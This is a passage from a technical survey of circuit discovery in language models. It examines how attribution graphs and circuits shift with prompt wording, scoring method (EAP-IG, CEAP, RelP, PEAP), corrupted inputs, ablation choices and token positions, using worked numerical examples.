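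Some recurring features represent the type of text rather than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature was in 87 of the 100 graphs, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. One reasoning feature appeared in 71 graphs for multi-step questions and in none for simple recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the multi-step questions. A feature can therefore appear in graphs for only one of two datasets without taking part in the reasoning that is supposed to distinguish them.

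Specificity also depends on what the graph explains. For toxicity, removing features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features found only in the next word's graph changed that word every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. Two graphs of the same model run can therefore include different important features.

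### Overlap across phrasings and subjects

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared feature graphs for differently worded factual questions. The questions covered state capitals, authors, company founders and painters, with five phrasings for each subject. A typical prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

| Questions about | Average Jaccard overlap | Overlap in early layers | Overlap in late layers |
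|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Company founders | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Authors | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Painters | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

All four averages were above chance, but they do not isolate the effect of wording. The number of comparisons matches the number of pairs of subjects (1,225 for the 50 states), so the figures seem to compare questions about Dallas with questions about Oakland, and some of the differences come from the change of city. Early layers overlap more than late ones in every row, which makes sense if early features process the shared form of the question and late features produce the answer.

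In one comparison, the Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 148 of the 265 features that appeared in either, an overlap of 0.56. Birardi and Paulo labelled each feature by testing it on a few related prompts. Of the shared features, 119 had the same label in both graphs and carried about half of the total influence on the answer. The other 29 had different labels, though the overlap figure still counts them as identical. For instance, 15 were labelled as promoting "Austin" in the Dallas graph and "Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These features may promote capital cities in general, or they may have different functions in the two contexts.

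#### Damage compared with redirection

The same study tested its labels by trying to change the model's answer. The researchers suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, to replace the first state's capital with the second's. They compared this with random sets of features of the same size from the same layers.

With default settings, the labelled features removed the original answer in 92.8% of attempts and produced the intended new one in 31.4%. The random features removed the original answer almost as often, in 83.4% of attempts, but produced the new one in only 4.6%. On questions about authors, random features removed the original answer more often than labelled ones (88.1% versus 64.4%).

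Almost any large enough disruption can therefore destroy an answer, but producing a particular new answer requires features that carry the right information. Necessity and the specificity gap both measure lost accuracy, so neither makes this distinction. However, Birardi and Paulo's redirection amplified features by a factor of 20 by default, which may put the model into unnatural states.

### What each unit can settle

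| Unit | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | Whether a task fails without the block | Which of its thousands of neurons the task needs |
| Attention head | Whether two prompts or tasks depend on the same head | Whether the head passes on the same information in both |
| Neuron | Whether a small part of the model matters more to one task than to others | Whether two prompts with different neurons use different mechanisms |
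| Feature | Whether recurring parts respond to the template, the subject or the answer | Whether graphs differ because of the model or because of how the dictionary divides up concepts |

Researchers can also count the directions of the signals that heads receive. In Franco and colleagues' study of IOI, this separated groups of prompts more clearly than counting heads did, but it makes exact matches rarer.

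The choice of unit affects the comparison, because smaller units generally make prompts look less alike and tasks look more distinct. A claim that a task has a consistent and specific circuit is much stronger if it holds for more than one unit. Researchers can also group small units by function before comparing graphs. If "Mary" and "Kelly" have separate features that do the same job, this grouping would count the features as a match, but researchers would first have to show that the job is the same.

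## How much of the variation comes from the extraction method

Even when researchers agree on the unit, two graphs can differ for three reasons. The model may have worked differently on the two prompts. The scores may contain errors, since methods such as EAP-IG only estimate the effects of patching. The rule that decides which edges to keep can also turn a tiny change in the scores into a different graph. Differences caused by errors or cut-offs are not evidence about how many circuits a model has for a task, so researchers need to know how much of the variation comes from these two sources.

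### Small changes near the cut-off

Suppose two edges have these scores on two prompts, and a graph keeps every edge that scores at least 0.50.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| b | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The graph for prompt 1 contains only a, and the graph for prompt 2 contains only b. Their Jaccard overlap is 0, although neither score changed by more than 0.02. A weighted version of the overlap avoids this by comparing the scores themselves:

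$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min\big(|s_1(e)|, |s_2(e)|\big)}{\sum_e \max\big(|s_1(e)|, |s_2(e)|\big)}$$

Here it gives 0.98/1.02, or 0.96.

Real graphs also contain edges that score far above the cut-off, so the effect of noise on overlap depends on how many edges score close to it. If 800 edges always qualify for a 1,000-edge circuit and noise determines which of 400 near-equal candidates fill the other 200 places, two such circuits share about 900 edges and have an overlap of 0.82. If only 500 edges always qualify and the other 500 places are filled from 5,000 candidates, the overlap falls to 0.38, even though both circuits contain the same 500 strongest edges.

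Many extraction routines amplify these changes by deleting edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit. If the only edge into a head drops below the cut-off, the routine also deletes the edges out of it. Wu and colleagues set a target of 826 edges for two agreement prompts and got circuits of 712 and 754 edges.

### Exact effects also vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a revised version of a 2025 study, treat circuit discovery as the estimation of an average. Each edge $e$ has a mean effect

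$$\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[s(e; x, x')\big]$$

over all prompts $x$ and corrupted versions $x'$ that belong to the task. Researchers estimate this mean from a limited dataset, then apply a selection rule to get a circuit. The circuit therefore depends on the dataset, the scoring method and the rule as well as on the model.

Activation patching gives the exact effect of an edge for a single prompt and a single corrupted version, so any spread in exact effects must come from the prompts and their corrupted versions. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt and measured the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). The coefficient was often about 0.5 for exact effects, but often above 1 for EAP scores.

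If the scores were normally distributed, an edge with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 would have the opposite sign from its mean on about 2% of prompts, and an edge with a coefficient of 1 would on about 16%. EAP scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor, so EAP adds noise only relative to the size of the score.

Prompts can use the same circuit even when their edge effects have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Suppose two edges have effects of 0.4 and 0.2 on one prompt and 1.2 and 0.6 on another. Each edge has a coefficient of 0.5, but the first edge is stronger on both prompts, and a graph with a fixed number of edges would not change. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern, which they call selective contribution scaling, among prompts from the same template. When the model's output differed more between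 the original and corrupted prompts, the strongest edges seemed to grow most, while weak edges changed little.

Computing exact effects takes so much computation that Méloux and colleagues did it for only one model and one task. They had to use estimates for other models and tasks, and the variation in those estimates includes both real differences and estimation error.

Averaging an edge's score over more prompts gives a more precise estimate of its mean. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean (a coefficient of variation of 1), then with 1,000 independent prompts the standard error is about 3% of the mean. This is small enough to identify the strongest edges, but many weaker ones may lie within 3% of the cut-off, where sampling error could change whether pruning keeps them.

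### Resampling and rewording the prompts

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and extracted a circuit from each using EAP-IG. In separate tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The tests covered three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version), but the detailed results omit greater-than in GPT-2 small.

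They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different outputs. The last two columns of the table leave out agreement because there were no paraphrases for it.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap without agreement | Circuit error without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
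| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Paraphrased prompts appear to give much lower circuit errors than new datasets, but the difference nearly disappears once both averages cover the same tasks.

Paraphrasing also changed the circuits least. This is compatible with the finding that different templates lead to different graphs, because a circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can stay much the same after paraphrasing even if the graphs for single prompts differ between templates. Wu and colleagues, however, cite the 2025 version of the study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

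The low overlap for the bootstrap is harder to explain. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size from the same generator, so the two should produce about the same amount of variation. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But the circuit error on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. A gap this large suggests that the tests also differed in some other way, perhaps in the size of the datasets or circuits.

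Most of the circuits were also very small. With the usual settings, the IOI circuits had 7 edges in both Llama models and 20 in GPT-2 small. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small had a single edge, which is why the agreement circuits in that model had an overlap of 1.00. Replacing two edges in a 7-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were less stable in the larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version. But the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so these figures are weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues' much larger circuits provide better evidence. They had an overlap of 0.58 when extracted from two halves of a set of prompts of the same kind.

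### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the scoring method, how they averaged scores, or the type of ablation. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven combinations of settings with a reference circuit, the median of the seven. On greater-than, one combination gave a 10-edge circuit that shared 3 edges with the 28-edge reference, an overlap of 0.09. Given the difference in size, the highest possible overlap was 0.36. On IOI, a 9-edge circuit shared one edge with the 6-edge reference.

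The circuit errors suggest that these overlaps arose because the small circuits contributed little to the model's performance, rather than because the model has many equally good circuits. The errors depended on the ablation and hardly at all on which edges the circuits contained. Five of the seven combinations used activations from corrupted prompts for the ablation, and all five circuits had an error of 0.20 on greater-than and 0.69 on IOI. With average activations for each token position instead, the errors rose to 0.41 and 0.82.

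Another test, on GPT-2 small, used inputs corrupted by adding random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, at nine levels from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise level, and the overlap between them was most variable at around 0.2. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a component can matter for a large disturbance but not for a small one.

### CEAP, a better estimate

If estimation error causes some of the instability, a more accurate scoring method should make circuits more stable. Wu and colleagues designed conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) to do this. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps and computes a gradient at each step. For one number $a$ carried by an edge, the two methods compute

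$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

where $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the rate at which the output changes with $a$. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed by equal amounts at each step. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the amount the activation actually changes, a sum known as conductance.

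The difference matters when an activation moves quickly through a range where it has no effect. The following example, from Wu and colleagues' proof, uses three steps and two edges whose effects add up.

| | Edge a | Edge b |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG score | 1.11 | 1.00 |
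| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Most of edge a's movement happens in the middle step, where it does not affect the output. EAP-IG spreads the movement evenly over the steps, so it overrates edge a and ranks it above edge b. A circuit limited to one edge would wrongly include edge a instead of edge b.

EAP-IG lacks a property that Wu and colleagues call additive order preservation. A method has this property if, whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, it gives larger absolute scores to the branches whose patching changes the output more. They prove that conductance always has this property and that integrated gradients do not. The proof does not guarantee a correct ranking in a whole transformer, where branches interact through later attention heads and MLP blocks.

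Wu and colleagues tested CEAP against EAP-IG on four datasets of 1,000 prompts each, drawn from about 10,000 prompts per task. They extracted a circuit from each dataset with each method and compared each method's six pairs of circuits, keeping templates separate. The tests covered IOI, agreement and greater-than in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits or about as much. Because both methods used the same models and prompts, the gain must come from the scoring, so estimation error must cause part of the instability of EAP-IG circuits. The paper shows the results only as curves for individual templates and circuit sizes, without an average gain.

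More stable circuits are not necessarily more faithful, because a method that returned the same edges for every dataset would have perfect overlap even if those edges did not reproduce the model's behaviour. CEAP circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, but not consistently better than EAP-IG circuits. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges than EAP-IG to reach low faithfulness error on nearly all agreement templates, while the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. One reason for the mixed results is that both methods score edges while the whole model changes gradually from one prompt to the other. When researchers test a circuit, they hold all edges outside it at their corrupted values, which puts the model in states that neither method uses to score edges.

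### Two scoring methods for the same task

EAP-IG and CEAP are closely related, so comparing them may understate how much the scoring method matters. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which is less similar. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Their component scores on the same prompt had a rank correlation of 0.36.

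By contrast, EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. A researcher comparing an EAP-IG circuit for one task with a RelP circuit for another could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

Much of the disagreement concerns MLP blocks. They make up nearly all of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, while RelP circuits contain far fewer of them. EAP-IG circuits also draw more on early layers. The shared MLP blocks inflate the 0.56, so the comparison with 0.23 is less striking than it looks.

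The comparison also cannot show which method is more accurate. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated well with true patching effects, but they tested edges in GPT-2 small, not components in the larger models used here. Patching each component directly would answer the question and take fairly little compute, since Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components.

### Repeated extraction and tied scores

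Apparent agreement between circuits can be an artefact too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a sparse one in which 75% of the weights are zero. Both have 1,024 attention heads and were trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For each extracted graph, Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most connections, then measured how much the two networks' lists overlapped.

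The overlap was 0.67 on prompts that both networks solved and 0.55 on near misses. But many heads tied on their number of connections, and the program broke these ties in a fixed numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03 in both cases, although the graphs and scores had not changed. Lists of ten heads that had shared seven or eight now shared about one head in every two comparisons.

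Breaking ties in a fixed order can create agreement because it repeats the same arbitrary choice. Suppose the same 40 heads are tied in both networks and only five places remain. Choosing by numerical order gives the same five heads both times, while two random choices would share fewer than one head on average.

Rankings without ties confirmed that the high overlap was an artefact. When Sheng and Fu ranked heads by the measured effect of ablating them, the two networks' top ten heads had an average overlap of 0.006 across nine tasks, compared with 0.005 by chance. The nine comparisons produced only one shared head in total. Low overlap is unsurprising because the networks were trained separately, so a head with a given number need not do the same job in both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether one model uses different heads on different prompts.

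Exact ties are probably rare with EAP-IG because its scores are continuous, but they are common with counts. For example, several heads can have an activation frequency of 1, so a list of the ten most frequent heads may depend on how the heads are numbered. A consensus set avoids this problem because it includes every part that reaches the threshold.

Sheng and Fu also extracted graphs twice from the same network, changing only the random seed, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80 for both networks. Random choices from the available groups would have given about 0.6 in the ordinary network and 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse one. Chance overlap is high when there are few groups to choose from. For instance, two sets of ten drawn from 12 groups must have an overlap of at least 0.67. The order of the groups was better evidence of repeatability,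 with an agreement score of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.4 by chance.

Changing the cut-off could also reverse a comparison between models. Sheng and Fu measured the sizes of graphs from models with three different training histories, keeping only as many parts as they needed to hold the loss below a set limit. Models first trained on a mixture of simple and combined proofs had the largest graphs at a limit of 0.04, but models first trained only on simple proofs had the largest at limits of 0.08 and above. Fewer than a third of the graphs met the 0.04 limit, the strictest, so the ranking there partly reflects what the procedure did when it couldn't meet the limit.

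### Differences that survive

The grouping of agreement templates is the best-supported difference between graphs of the same task. The groups appear with CEAP, which reduces estimation error, and they do not depend on a cut-off. ACC++, a very different method, also finds groups that follow the form of the prompt.

The contrast that Li and Subramani found between components and neurons also appears with both EAP-IG and RelP, even though the two methods select different parts for a circuit. It may still depend on circuit size, which was the same for both methods. Rai and colleagues' result on mixed tasks also appeared with direct patching, so it does not depend on estimated scores.

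Modest differences in overlap are much weaker evidence. Rai and colleagues found overlaps between variants of a task that were not much lower than the 0.58 for repeated extractions, so the differences between variants could come largely from noise. The presence of a particular edge near the cut-off is weaker evidence still, especially if a model has redundant routes to the answer.

The exact effects that Méloux and colleagues computed could provide a more direct test. Someone could group the effects by template and name order, then compare the rankings of edges within and between groups. If the rankings differed more between groups than within them, neither estimation error nor a cut-off could be the cause.

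## How corrupted inputs and token positions change the graph

Even a perfectly measured patching effect depends on two choices researchers make before running the model. They choose a corrupted input, which determines what a patch removes, and they decide whether to count an edge once for the whole prompt or separately at each token position. Either choice can change a prompt's graph even when the model stays the same.

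### What a contrast can reveal

Patching finds the parts of a model that behave differently on two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines what the experiment tests. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has at least three natural corrupted versions.

| Corrupted version | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to" | The first clause | No name repeats |
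| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | The first clause, and the fact that a name repeats | Which name repeats, and so the answer |
| "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to" | The sentence frame | Every name, and no name repeats |

In the "Sally" version, the duplicate token and induction heads have no repeated name to detect, so the S-inhibition heads have no signal to pass on and the name movers stop favouring "Mary". Patching should reveal all four classes of head.

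In the version where "Mary" repeats, a head that only signalled "some name occurs twice" would give the same output as on the original prompt, so patching would not detect it. A head that passes on which name repeats, or where it first occurred, would give a different output. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly pass on a position, so this contrast should reveal them clearly, along with the name movers, whose attention shifts from "Mary" to "John". The effects should also be larger. If the logit difference is 3.6 on the original prompt, it might be 0.2 with "Sally" and −3.6 with "Mary", which makes the gap from the original about twice as large with "Mary". These are predictions based on the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads, and patching with both contrasts would test them.

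Neither version can show how the previous token heads handle the first "John". Transformers like GPT-2 don't attend to later tokens, so every activation before the first changed token is the same in both runs. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the two prompts began with the same 17 tokens, and the attribution scores at these positions were exactly zero in all 75 runs.

Changing all three names would make the previous token heads visible, because the first clause would then differ too. But it would also change the output of any head that carries a name for an unrelated reason. *Beyond Patching* advises that the two prompts differ only in the feature the task depends on, since other differences add irrelevant variation to the scores. However, such a minimal change can hide early steps of the computation.

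*Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of how to shrink circuits by further training, uses a copying task in which the pair A B appears four times before a final A. Its corrupted version replaces every B with C. This keeps the repetition, so comparing the two inputs isolates what the model copies, not how it detects repetition. For subject-verb agreement, the usual corrupted version of "The keys on the cabinet" changes "keys" to "key", which also removes the conflict between a plural and a singular noun. *Circuit Condensation* changes both nouns, as in "The key on the cabinets". The conflict remains, so the comparison does not reveal a head that responds only to the conflict.

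A poorly chosen contrast can produce a graph of the wrong behaviour. Wu and Barez criticise the MIB benchmark, a test of circuit discovery methods, for corrupting multiple-choice questions by relabelling the options from (A), (B), (C), (D) to (1), (2), (3), (4). The resulting circuits consist mainly of edges that match labels. Wu and Barez replace the question instead, and get edges that connect the question to the options.

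The corrupted prompt must also change the answer to reveal how the model finds that answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, separates changes that alter the answer from changes that preserve it, such as paraphrases. It reserves answer-preserving changes for testing whether a known circuit survives rewording, and warns researchers who try to use them to discover circuits.

Per-prompt graphs also vary partly because each prompt is usually contrasted with its own corrupted version. If one prompt's third name is "Sally" and another's is "Tom", some of the difference between their graphs may come from these names. Extracting several graphs for one prompt, each with a different third name, would measure this effect.

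### The "01" and "00" contrasts

Ferrando and Voita use the greater-than task to argue that patching is fragile. When the start year in their contrast prompts ended in 01, as in earlier patching work, the same heads stayed important. They attribute this to the model still having to rule out 00. When the start year ended in 00, the greater-than heads became less important.

They conclude that patching results are subjective because they depend on a template that a person chose. The results do depend on the template, but the 01 result does not show that patching with 01 fails. Activation frequency measures whether a head is on the route, whereas the effect of patching depends on what the head writes. If the original start year is 1741, a head that passes on "41" in one run and "01" in the other is active in both, so subtracting the frequencies removes it. Patching would still detect it, because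 replacing "above 41" with "above 01" makes low numbers acceptable.

The explanation for the difference between the contrasts also looks incomplete. Requiring an end year later than 1701 rules out 00 and 01, while requiring one later than 1700 rules out only 00. That difference seems too small to make the comparison unnecessary. Tokenization may contribute, because a tokenizer may keep a common round year like 1700 as a single token, leaving no separate "00" for a head to attend to.

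Different contrasts do not always lead to different mechanisms. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, for circuits that identify repeated segments in a protein. It compared four ways of corrupting the inputs. The circuits found with one method, named after the BLOSUM table of amino-acid similarities, were largely contained in those found with the other methods, especially when the repeats were only approximate. After testing each circuit with the other corruptions, the study concluded that the choice of corruption affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. The results probably agreed because all four methods were meant to isolate the same ability, whereas the contrasts for IOI test somewhat different things.

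### Six choices in an ablation experiment

The corrupted input is only one part of an ablation experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons or features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single edge or a whole path |
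| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions or only specified ones |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on the corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which made all six choices the same way. They then varied the choices for three published circuits while keeping the circuits fixed.

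For IOI, the starting point was the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues had reported for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages over similar prompts, except at the positions where the circuit used those heads. Miller and colleagues found that several changes to this procedure moved the score:

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With specified positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version of the test best matches the published circuit, which consists of edges at particular positions.
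- Taking replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it. The drop was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- Ablating at every position instead of only the specified ones lowered it.
- Averaging over more corrupted prompts raised it.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated a percentage. If the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0, this method gives a faithfulness of 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging them gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages.

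Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average does not show. The middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. BABA prompts scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts, so a test can give the same circuit a higher score on one name order than on the other.

The Docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The circuit performed much better when Miller and colleagues replaced the values on ablated edges with averages than with values from corrupted prompts. Its score fell when they kept its parts only at the token positions named in the original description, which suggests that other positions are also important. The original test of faithfulness had not applied this restriction.

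A third case shows why averages and corrupted prompts can give different results. Pythia-2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all its activations with averages removes the athlete's identity and leaves an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gives 0%, because those activations point to a particular wrong answer. A circuit therefore has to overcome a false signal in the second test, but only has to make up for missing information in the first.

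### Whether a correct circuit exists before the ablation is fixed

Miller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from small models whose algorithm is known. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles a simple program into the weights of a transformer. One Tracr model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses an edge from the input to an attention head only to get information about token positions.

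Positions are the same in every string of the same length. If a researcher replaces the value of the edge that carries position information with its value from another string of that length, the information doesn't change, so a circuit can omit the edge. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. The correct circuit therefore differs by one edge between the two methods, even though the program and prompts are identical.

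The study that introduced ACDC treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, but the three discovery methods it compared used or approximated replacing activations with those from other prompts. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components and changed the reference circuit to match this kind of ablation. All three then recovered it perfectly.

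They conclude that the optimal circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher specifies the ablation and the measure of performance. In IOI, if the ablation sets activations to zero, the circuit has to include the decision to produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar IOI prompts preserves that decision, so the circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between the names. An average over ordinary web text would not preserve it, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the researcher names the dataset.

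The Tracr example proves that this can happen, but scores can also differ when the question is the same. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit with specified positions by ablating at those positions. An average based on too few prompts is a poor estimate. Miller and colleagues' claim is strongest for the replacement value, where zero and an average remove different information and either may be a reasonable choice.

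*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) accepts the conclusion that the best circuit depends on the evaluation method as well as the prompts, and uses AutoCircuit, the software that Miller and colleagues released. The later tests by Méloux and colleagues are also consistent with this conclusion, since the error of their small circuits depended on the type of ablation and hardly at all on the edges.

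### One edge at many positions

In a standard circuit graph, an edge represents the same connection at every token position. The duplicate token heads matter at the second "John" and the name movers matter at the final "to", but a circuit that contains one of their edges contains it at all 14 positions. Most of these copies may not contribute to the task. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, 64–74% of the total attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

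Researchers usually give each edge a single score by adding up its scores at all positions. The sum can misrank edges in two ways, as in this made-up example.

| Edge | At the second "John" | At "gave" | At "to" | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1.0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Edge a has the strongest effect at any single position, but it ranks last because its scores cancel when summed across positions. Edge c ranks first because its small scores add up. A circuit limited to two edges would contain b and c.

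In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they compared ordinary sums over positions with sums of absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two. Lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the gap. To detect overestimation, they compared sums of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, and the lists differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for different samples. Ignoring positions therefore distorted the ranking, though about five sixths of the top edges were the same in each comparison.

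Graphs without token positions can also make two prompts' circuits look more similar than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that their main method could not detect when common and rare tokens used the same edge at different positions. Both circuits would contain the edge, so the overlap measure would count it as a match.

Labelling edges by token number can make the graphs for two name orders look more different than they are. In the ABBA sentence about Mary and John, a name mover takes information from "Mary", the second token, but in the BABA version "Mary" is the fourth token. The two graphs therefore have different edges, though the edges match if positions are labelled by role, such as "indirect object".

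### Position-aware edge scores

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which treats each component as a separate node at every token position. For an edge between two components at the same position, PEAP uses the ordinary EAP score but doesn't add it to the scores from other positions.

A graph like this also needs edges between positions, because attention is how information moves from one token to another. PEAP connects each head at position $t$ to the same head at each position $t'$ up to $t$. There are three edges per pair, one each for the value, the key and the query. To score one of these edges, it replaces the corresponding vector with its value from the corrupted prompt and recalculates the head's output. The score is

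$$g(e) \approx (z^{*}_{h_t} - z_{h_t})^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_{h_t}} M(x)$$

where $z_{h_t}$ is the head's original output at position $t$, $z^{*}_{h_t}$ is the recalculated output, and $M$ is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference.

Suppose a name mover at "to" places 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". With full attention there, it would add 3.0 to the logit difference, and what it copies from other positions adds nothing. If the corrupted value vector at "Mary" also adds nothing, swapping it in lowers the logit difference by 0.8 × 3.0, or 2.4. If replacing the key instead lowers the attention on "Mary" to 0.5, the logit difference falls by 0.3 × 3.0, or 0.9. The value and key edges therefore separate what the head copies from why it attends there. PEAP calculates the change inside the head exactly and uses a linear estimate only for the effect on the rest of the model.

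The resulting graphs for IOI prompts in the ABBA order average about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 18 times as many as the standard graph, and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node with no path from an embedding.

The first test of PEAP used the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with 500 prompts to find circuits and 500 to test them. PEAP circuits reached similar faithfulness to standard EAP circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction arises because a circuit without positions includes each edge at all 12 positions in the prompt, so an edge that matters at only one position adds 11 unnecessary copies. This could account for a factor of up to 12, and the rest must come from better selection.

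### Schemas for prompts of different length

In the greater-than prompts, each token position has the same role in every prompt, so researchers can average scores position by position. Most datasets aren't aligned this way. For IOI, Wang and colleagues marked five important positions by hand, including the two names and the last word. Haklay and colleagues generalise this approach with a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. The subject span, for example, could be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and both words of "Black Plague" in another prompt.

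A schema with $k$ spans defines an abstract graph with $k$ positions. The score of an abstract edge $e$ is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $f_x(e)$ contains all edges of prompt $x$ that connect the same components within the same spans. If an edge scores 0.6 at "war" in one prompt and 0.3 and 0.5 at the two words of "Black Plague" in another, its abstract score is (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 0.7. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers convert each abstract edge back into the corresponding real edges.

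Adding scores within a span brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, since opposite scores can cancel and small scores can accumulate in a long span. Short spans reduce this risk, but they are harder to match across prompts with different wording.

Writing schemas by hand takes time and requires knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues automated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024:

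1. Give the language model three groups of five prompts and ask for a schema for each group.
2. Ask it to combine the three schemas into one.
3. Check that it can apply the combined schema to at least 80% of the 15 prompts, and start again if it cannot.
4. Have it divide every prompt in the dataset into the spans of the schema, and discard prompts with missing, overlapping or misordered spans.

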